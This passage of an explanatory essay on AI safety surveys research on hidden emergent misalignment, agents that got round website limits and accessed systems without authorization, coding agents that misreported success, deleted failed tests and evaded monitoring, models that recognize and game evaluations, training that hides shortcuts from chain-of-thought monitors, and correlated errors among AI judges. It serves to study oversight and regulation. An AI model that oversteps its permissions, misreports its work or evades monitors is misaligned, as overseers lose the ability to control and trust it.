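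They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When the researchers told the model to write its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25%. It was still 22% when only a fifth of the examples were insecure code. Training a model on 10,000 good conversations after the bad code did not fully help either. The model could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a question resembled the code.

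Another remedy is inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used on its own models. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behavior acceptable, for instance by stating that shortcuts are allowed, so that the model does not learn to behave badly in general. Dubiński and colleagues found that this prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but that misalignment appeared when a prompt included the instruction. Harmless instructions with similar wording also triggered it, as did some with the opposite meaning. Using training examples that came from the model's own output or included its reasoning reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it. The models trained on code for security classes also had hidden misalignment, which appeared when a question mentioned education.

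Testers could miss this. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the cue, and the model gives a misaligned answer to a quarter of those, a tester who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 78% chance of seeing nothing wrong. At the same rate, a company that handles a million prompts a day would send out about 250 misaligned answers in that time.

Inspecting the training data may not reveal the cause either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed sequences that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned, even though a technician reading every line of them would have found nothing wrong. The effect did not appear when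 the two models were built from different base models, so training on numbers is not dangerous in general.

All these researchers set out to cause misalignment. In a company's training data, a few bad examples would be mixed with many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that this mixing makes misalignment rarer but also harder to find. After changing one part of a general-purpose AI's behavior, a developer has to test seemingly unrelated behavior too, without being sure which situations would reveal a problem.

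### Agents that work around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what agents running on Claude did when they had access to real websites. In some cases Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server. In others it submitted a sensitive form it should not have, reached data behind a fee or an access check, or got around limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them significantly less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

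Unlike a drill, an AI agent that meets a barrier during a task can look for a way past it, even if it has no hidden goal. An employee in the same position would usually recognize a paywall or a police form as a reason to stop and ask.

Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The company intends to keep access off until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). It also acknowledged that its alignment training, which is meant to give models the right aims and habits, was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer.

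Agents may appear to behave worse in tests than in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in both settings. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and false descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The findings are reassuring about everyday use, although some of Anthropic's cases came from the company's own internal use. The findings also mean that an agent's conduct depends on how it interprets its situation, which an operator can't directly control.

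### Control from outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would not expect training alone to keep an agent under control. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Many people who worry about advanced AI assume that a capable enough system will get power, so they concentrate on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but they want to prevent capable systems from getting dangerous amounts of power.

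Engineers already have many ways to do this. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a program can reach only the files and tools it needs for its task. Monitoring alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it breaks down, and a circuit breaker stops it when some measure passes a limit. Designers can also make actions reversible so that people can undo mistakes. None of these methods requires anyone to understand how a model works inside or to approve every step it takes. They also fit Collingridge's advice, because they keep mistakes easy to correct.

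Outside controls are also necessary because, whatever a model's aims, a harmful request can look the same as a harmless one. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password can ask a model for a persuasive email without explaining its purpose, and the model cannot distinguish this from a request for ordinary marketing. Email filters and better login security can stop the attack regardless of who or what wrote the message.

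Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give important work to an AI system that takes instructions too literally. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with a factory. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deceit, and controls outside the model provide further protection if those methods fail.

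Poor control sometimes hurts companies in the market as well. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and lost its license, and its owner eventually gave up on the service. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains these outcomes. They leave open how much Tesla's aggressive approach will hurt it.

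Banks employ thousands of people who have plans of their own, and they do not rely only on hiring honest ones. They limit what each clerk can approve, require two signatures for large payments and audit the accounts. So an AI system with plans of its own is not necessarily beyond human control. But the bank's controls are effective partly because clerks fear prison, work at human speed and can't start a hundred copies of themselves.

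### Wide permissions and work that is hard to check

Least privilege is easiest to apply to a program that does one kind of task. An expenses program needs one folder and one form. An assistant that answers email, books travel and pays invoices needs access to the inbox, the calendar and the company's money. The company could grant access for one job at a time and withdraw it afterward, but then someone has to decide what each job needs. The more general the assistant, the more often someone has to make that decision, and the more tempting it is to grant all the access at once.

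Permissions are also better at controlling which systems an agent can reach than what it does there. An agent that can read a web page in a browser can usually submit a form on it too. Some actions can't be undone. For example, Сизов recounts that one of the forms Claude submitted gave the Philadelphia police false information about a murder. An engineer can set separate permissions for reading and submitting, or hold every form for approval, but has to think of this in advance.

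Outside controls also depend on the people who set them up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in all four of the earlier, more serious incidents, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access. Someone had misconfigured the test, leaving it connected to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed some transcripts with internet access, so it didn't discover the fourth incident, from January, until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

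Anthropic has since strengthened the barriers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic reviewed recent tests that ran inside its own isolation software, it found no case in which a model had broken through the isolation to reach something forbidden. It did find that people had set up several environments wrongly and that models had used the gaps, though without compromising any outside system. These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary engineering can contain present models, but they also show that containment depends heavily on people setting up the environments correctly.

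Monitoring is weakest where nobody can easily tell good work from bad. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organization Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Others falsely claimed approval from reviewing agents, or added code to the main version of a project without permission.

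If about 2% of sessions produced a seriously misleading report, a company with 1,000 sessions a day would get about 20 such reports daily. A manager who checked one session in 20 would catch about one of them. Programming is among the easier kinds of work to check, because someone can run the code. A misleading market analysis or legal opinion might do no visible damage for a year.

This weakens the commercial argument too. A car crash is easy to notice and to blame on the car's maker. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media feeds, whose harms are so hard to trace to a particular product that neither the market nor regulators did much to make them safer. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others social media. Work that customers can't judge will probably resemble social media, at least until someone finds an easy way to check it. Narayanan and Kapoor also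 admit that market pressure offers little protection if one company is so large that its failure would harm everyone, and they leave military AI out of their argument.

The claim that AI systems must earn trust in minor work before anyone gives them important work assumes that good conduct in minor work carries over to important work. The fishing-trip result is a small example of conduct that did not carry over.

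### Tools or agents

The simplest way to restore the first condition would be to build AI systems that only answer questions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system a *tool AI* and gave the example of Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it to the driver. An agent would also drive the route. Karnofsky argued that in most software, programmers can separate the calculation from the action and leave the action to a person.

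The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not keep AI systems limited to giving advice. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and directions are only a substitute for being taken there. Human approval of each step also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes an AI system 54 minutes and a person needs another 6 to check it. Skipping the check saves 10% of the time. If a new system does the same work 100 times as fast, the check takes up about 92% of the total, so there is far more pressure to skip it.

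Gwern gives the example of chess. When people first played in teams with computers, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By about 2007, the people were losing games mainly through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a wrong click. In high-speed trading, a firm that waited for human approval could not compete. Trading without that approval could be expensive. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes.

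Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose its next experiment, or decide which data to study and for how long, learns more from the same effort than one that takes whatever it receives. An agent can also do anything a tool does, by answering and taking no other action. This last point assumes the agent has learned when not to act, and Anthropic's cases show that current agents have not fully learned this.

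Narayanan and Kapoor also reject requiring human approval for every action, because it would be uncompetitive. Their preferred controls avoid most of the delay, since a program can block a forbidden action in a fraction of a second. Gwern's argument is therefore strong against human approval of each step but much weaker against automatic limits. It still applies to limits that make an agent less useful, such as narrow permissions.

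Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether broad ability requires an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a large collection of AI services that each do a limited task and then stop. Together they could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services. To plan a hospital, for instance, one system might propose designs, another look for faults and a third estimate costs, while people decide what to build. No single system would need a long-term goal or access to everything.

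*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as taking for granted the importance of concerns about dangerous agents, and adds that people who can build safe systems could probably use the same methods to build unsafe agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a stronger objection. It argues that developers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one, because training AI systems on harder problems tends to make them act more like agents. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

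Developers can still decide what a model is connected to, regardless of how it behaves. A model that can only produce text for a person to read can't submit a form. The commercial trend is away from Drexler's design, since the leading companies now sell agents that work for hours with many tools. But a company can still use his design inside a product by having one system propose an action and a separate one, with different permissions, carry it out. The separation takes time and money, so companies are most likely to keep it where delay matters little, where a mistake would be worse for them than the delay, or where the law requires it.

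## Making technology safe by trial and error

Engineers limit what a machine can do partly because they expect it to go wrong sometimes. If a mistake does only limited damage, they can learn from it and build a better machine. People who expect AI to become safe this way often point to aviation, which has one of the best records of learning from failure.

### How flying became safe

In January 1954, a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke apart over the Mediterranean near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers looked for a cause. They suspected a fire and made dozens of changes, and the planes flew again in March. About two weeks later, another Comet broke apart near Naples, killing 21 people.

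British investigators recovered much of the first wreck from the seabed. They also put a Comet's fuselage in a tank and repeatedly pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate the pressure changes of flight. After about 3,000 flights, real and simulated, the cabin wall split at the corner of an opening. Each flight had strained the metal, and cracks had grown from the places where the stress was highest. De Havilland rebuilt the Comet with thicker skin and rounder windows, and other manufacturers used what the investigators had learned.

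Airlines also had to learn from each other's mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing there, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976, the US government set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, so that warnings like United's would reach everyone.

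Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 how the risk to airline passengers worldwide had changed:

| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, or roughly by half every decade. But even this industry sometimes learns too slowly. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after its software responded to one faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Regulators let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second crash five months later brought the death toll to 346.

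### The argument for learning from mistakes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, expects AI to become safe in much the same way. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC that nobody had invented turbojets yet, but that they eventually became "incredibly reliable and safe". Frank Whittle did apply for a patent on one in 1930, but nobody ran one until 1937. The engines of the first jet fighter to see combat typically needed an overhaul after 10 to 25 hours, while a modern airliner's engine can run for 20,000 hours or more.

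LeCun accepts that mistakes with AI may hurt some people, as mistakes with cars and planes have, but he doesn't think they will wipe out humanity. He expects AI to progress in steps, becoming as capable as a rat well before it matches a person, so engineers would have working machines to improve along the way.

Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarizes a talk in which LeCun said that AI could be safe by design and compared its risk to the risk of flying. He meant a design in which the system pursues explicit objectives, and he doesn't think today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Jet engineers knew what each part was supposed to do and could examine it when it failed. Companies are building their most capable agents on language models, which nobody designed part by part, so LeCun's confidence in his design doesn't fully apply to them.

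The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He criticized the rule that nobody should try something new until they can prove it harmless, which he called "trial without error". People can't know all of a technology's dangers in advance, and the rule also keeps them from discovering how the technology might make life safer. A new drug, for example, may have side effects but also cure a disease. Wildavsky recommended many small and varied trials, so that errors would come early and do little damage.

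He distinguished between *anticipation*, preventing a particular danger in advance, and *resilience*, being able to recover from dangers nobody foresaw. He thought anticipation was better when people could predict a danger and knew how to prevent it, but that this was rarer than regulators believed. The philosopher Robert Goodin had argued that trial and error was unsuitable for nuclear power, because people can learn that way only if errors are small and quickly noticed and corrected. Their disagreement was largely about how often those conditions hold.

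Trial and error worked well in aviation because of five conditions:

1. People noticed failures. An airliner that crashes is hard to miss.
2. The damage was limited. Aviation's deadliest accident, a runway collision in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, but the industry and everyone else carried on.
3. Investigators could usually find the cause.
4. Safeguards mostly failed independently, so a second one could catch what the first missed.
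5. Behavior in tests was a good guide to behavior in use.

### Noticing failures and finding their causes

OpenAI did not know that its agents had hacked Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). Less dramatic failures are even easier to miss, and an agent may have learned to avoid detection. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains how ordinary training could teach an agent to do this.

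Suppose that training gives an agent 10 points for finishing a task and takes away 50 if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. An agent that follows the rule finishes half its tasks and averages 5 points per task. One that breaks the rule finishes every task, and if the monitor catches it 8% of the time, it averages 10 − 4 = 6 points. Training therefore favors breaking the rule. If the agent gets better at avoiding the monitor and is caught only 4% of the time, its average rises to 8. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe. Aircraft engineers don't have this problem, because inspecting a wing doesn't make its cracks harder to find.

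Developers looking for the cause of a failure have some advantages over crash investigators, because they can keep a complete record of what an agent did and run the same model again from the same starting point. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Users complained almost at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It traced the problem to several changes that had each seemed helpful separately, including a new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It then added tests for flattery.

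In that case, the failure was visible in ordinary conversations and harmed few people before OpenAI fixed it. Replaying a model's actions is less useful when nobody knows something went wrong. Even when developers can identify the step at which an agent misbehaved, they may still not know why it chose that step or whether a repair will work in other situations. Laws in some places now require AI companies to report serious incidents, but companies can report only the incidents they notice.

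### Failures that allow no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks trial and error cannot work for AI capable of defeating humanity. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that developers must get such a system's aims right on the "first critical try", because if they get them wrong, the system will kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. He thought people could solve the problem in principle if they had decades and unlimited attempts, as they have solved other hard problems.

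Developers can practice on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky doubts that this will prepare them for stronger ones. A weak AI whose aims conflict with its developers' has nothing to gain from open resistance because it would fail. A much stronger one might succeed, and developers can't observe how an AI behaves in that position until one is in it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units where another's expected metric ones, but it could learn from the mistake because it had lost only a spacecraft.

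The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that Yudkowsky had combined two separate claims. Christiano agreed that developers may have only one chance to get the critical system right, but argued that they can still learn useful things from earlier experiments and failures. For example, researchers can deliberately train a harmless model to deceive them and then test which methods detect the deception.

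Others doubt that there will be a single critical moment. If AI improves gradually, as LeCun expects, a system should fail at something dangerous before another succeeds at it. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument from the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents were bad at covering their tracks. But warnings help only if people understand them before the next system is ready. The Comet returned to service with its fault still in place about ten weeks after the first of the two crashes. AI companies often release new models every few months, so they could also release one before they understand the last failure.

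Much of this dispute is about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. No past case settles this, because no AI system has been able to overpower humanity. Researchers can gather some evidence by checking whether safety methods developed for one generation of models work on the next without changes. If the methods failed each time models became more capable, Christiano's reply would look weaker.

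### When safeguards fail together

Engineers usually rely on several safeguards at once. Suppose a developer has three checks that each miss 10% of faults. If the checks fail independently, then out of 1,000 faults, 100 get past the first check, 10 of those get past the second and one gets past all three, or 0.1%. If all three rely on the same language model, they may miss the same 100 faults, or 10%. The failure of several safeguards at once from one shared cause is called a *common-mode failure*.

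Aircraft have failed this way too. The DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and its makers considered it almost impossible for all three to fail. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the debris cut the lines of all three systems. The pilots steered with the two remaining engines and crash-landed in Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died. The manufacturer then added a valve to keep fluid in one of the systems if something cut its lines.

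Even a small overlap in how checks fail can ruin the benefit of having several. Reliability engineers often use a simple model in which some of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause and the rest are independent. The table applies this model to the three checks.

| Part of each check's misses that all three share | Faults that get past all three, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 10% | About 11 |
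| 50% | About 50 |
| All | 100 |

Language models share errors far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

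Part of this overlap may come from tempting wrong answers that people would also fall for, but that wouldn't make the models any more useful for checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it usually overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their answers correct when they matched its own mistakes.

Shared judgments can also leave someone without a second chance. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each firm interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor matches for the job, so the extra rejections may not all have been mistakes.

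Later work found similar overlap in newer models:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74–0.82. Some questions may have been in the training data, which could have distorted the result.
- On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.
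- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a second opinion from an AI model is worth. They had models judge which of two answers was better and calculated

number of independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were therefore worth only about 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

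If two checks each miss 10% of faults and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of faults that both miss is 1% + ρ × 9%. A correlation of 0.56 gives about 6%, six times the share for independent checks. If the errors of three checks overlapped in the simple way the table assumes, about 59 of the 1,000 faults would get past all three, compared with one if the checks were independent. The 0.56 figure comes from judging ordinary answers, so the overlap in detecting dangerous behavior could be higher or lower.

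Buying models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly.

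Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. But the check misses the error if both models answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

Combining judges works better when they differ more from each other. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with smaller open models. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The larger group's majority vote was slightly more accurate than that of the six leading models but slightly less accurate than that of the best three.

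Checks that don't use a language model could be even more independent. A permission system that blocks payments above $1,000 will do so even if a model misclassifies a payment as harmless. A human reviewer may also notice different faults, unless she asks the same model to summarize what she is reviewing. But people can make the same mistake when configuring several checks, so using different kinds of check does not guarantee independence.

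Independence between safety checks matters most for failures that allow no second attempt. Suppose developers build ten powerful systems, each with a 20% chance of a fault that would cause a catastrophe. If each system gets one check that misses 10% of such faults, it has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 18%. Three such checks per system would reduce that to about 0.2% if they were independent, but would leave it at 18% if they always missed the same faults.

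### When tests don't predict real behavior

De Havilland had tested the Comet's cabin before the crashes. A test section survived many thousands of pressure cycles, but the two planes that broke apart had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights. The test section was stronger than the cabins passengers flew in because the company had overloaded it in an earlier test, which strengthened the metal around the openings.

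AI tests can also miss how people will use a system. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved bizarrely in long conversations. Its developers apparently had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Developers can correct that kind of mistake by testing longer conversations.

A harder problem arises when a system behaves differently because it is being tested. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected the official emissions test and turned pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the excess emissions by measuring exhaust in ordinary traffic.

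Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but a language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Research in 2026 found that models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether its model recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms. A model that recognizes a test will not necessarily behave better in it, and the comparison of OpenAI's agents showed that agents can behave worse in tests than in ordinary use.

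Suppose 10% of models have a serious fault and a test catches 90% of those without failing any good model. About 1.1% of the models that pass are then faulty. If the faulty models recognize the test half the time and behave well when they do, the test catches only 45% of them, and about 5.8% of the models that pass are faulty. Passing is then much weaker evidence of safety, but every model that fails still has a fault.

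Developers can also look for signs of bad behavior in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. This helps only if the model writes down what it is doing. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run.

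If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned could have concluded that the model was improving. The run was small and was not part of the training of any model that Google released. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often.

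Other companies have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) warns that such accidents can make deliberate misbehavior look unintentional. It adds that future models could inherit the misleading style of reasoning if developers train them on examples from the affected models. It also notes that Anthropic's claims about risk had not relied much on reading the chain of thought.

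The damage may depend on the details of the training. OpenAI investigated one such accident and presented evidence that its models had not become harder to monitor as a result. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Publishing such accidents lets other developers learn from them, as pilots do from NASA's reporting system. But developers would need an experiment like Google's comparison run to tell whether a model had become more honest or was just disclosing less.

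### Where trial and error still works

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US share prices fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. During this Flash Crash, a safety mechanism on the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterward. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

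In June, before the official investigation was finished, regulators approved circuit breakers that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. In August 2015, a later version halted trading nearly 1,300 times in one day, sometimes making it harder for prices to settle, so the exchanges changed the rules again. Trial and error worked because everyone noticed the problem, detailed trading records existed, and exchanges could reverse much of the damage. Regulators could also stop trading without understanding every program's behavior.

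Self-driving cars have also improved by learning from accidents, though not at every company. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept reclassifying her. They also found that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

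In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later and said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024.

Waymo expanded more slowly. Its own researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same cities and estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injuries. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses. Copying the software helped here because one update could correct the whole fleet, whereas human drivers have to learn the same lesson one by one. But a faulty update can also reach every car at once, so a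 cautious company tries each update on a few cars first.

AI developers have corrected some of their failures in similar ways. Fortune reported that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused training of new models for two weeks, monitored its agents more closely and isolated its test environments better. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test in which the incident happened. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment tests that can stop the company from using a model internally. OpenAI also retests the model against tricks that got past its safeguards in earlier testing, much as an aircraft maker checks a new design for old faults.

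In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had failed its tests. It had planned to release the model in October but dropped it after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its assigned task.

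The decision shows that tests can still find serious faults before release, even if some models recognize when they are being tested. It doesn't show how many faults the tests miss, and it depended on a company being willing to give up or delay a product. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praises OpenAI's choice but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Aircraft manufacturers do not make that decision alone, because a government agency has to certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers.

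## Regulating a technology by its intended use

A government agency can certify an airliner because everyone knows what an airliner is for. Much product-safety law similarly depends on someone being able to list a product's uses in advance. The maker states an *intended purpose*, the use for which it places the product on the market, and assesses the risks of that use. A regulator who knows the field then checks the evidence.

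### How the FDA checks a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, from bandages to pacemakers, and a device's intended use helps determine its class. The maker of a medium-risk device can usually get permission to sell it by showing that it is about as safe and effective as a device already on the market with the same intended use. The stated use therefore affects both how closely the FDA examines a device and what it compares the device with.

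In April 2018, the FDA allowed the company IDx to sell software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The intended use was limited to detecting more than mild disease in adults with diabetes, using one model of camera. It excluded pregnant patients and people who had already had laser treatment or eye surgery. In a trial with 900 patients at 10 clinics, the software correctly classified 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. These figures were useful to the FDA because it knew which patients, camera and question they applied to.

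A language model can answer questions about eye disease and thousands of other conditions. If 10,000 medical questions each needed a 900-patient trial, the trials would need 9 million patients. The developer may avoid the trials by selling the model as a general-purpose chatbot and making no medical claims, because it then hasn't declared a medical purpose. Doctors who use the chatbot to check treatment plans are then relying on it for something the FDA never examined.

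People did not always use earlier technologies as intended, either. Doctors may prescribe a drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved, and David Radley and his colleagues estimated in 2006 that they did so in 21% of prescriptions for common drugs. But those drugs had at least passed trials for one use, and a licensed doctor was responsible for the others, whereas a general-purpose model may have no approved use.

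### How the EU AI Act changed

When the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) contrasts a system for screening job applicants, which faced strict rules, with a spam filter, which did not. The European Commission's *AI Act* also lists exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places few or no duties on most other systems.

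*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) points out that general-purpose AI is hard to assign to a risk category based on purpose, because it is not limited to a specific one. The Future of Life Institute and other organizations warned the European Commission about this gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

The first response was to exempt general-purpose systems. In November 2021, Slovenia was chairing the Council of the European Union, where member governments negotiate laws. Its draft, the Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), stated that these systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), duties would begin only when someone offered or used the system for a specific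 application that the Act covered. Uuk, who helped shape the later rules, describes this draft as an early hint that general-purpose AI needed its own treatment, which is a generous description because the draft placed no duties on the developer.

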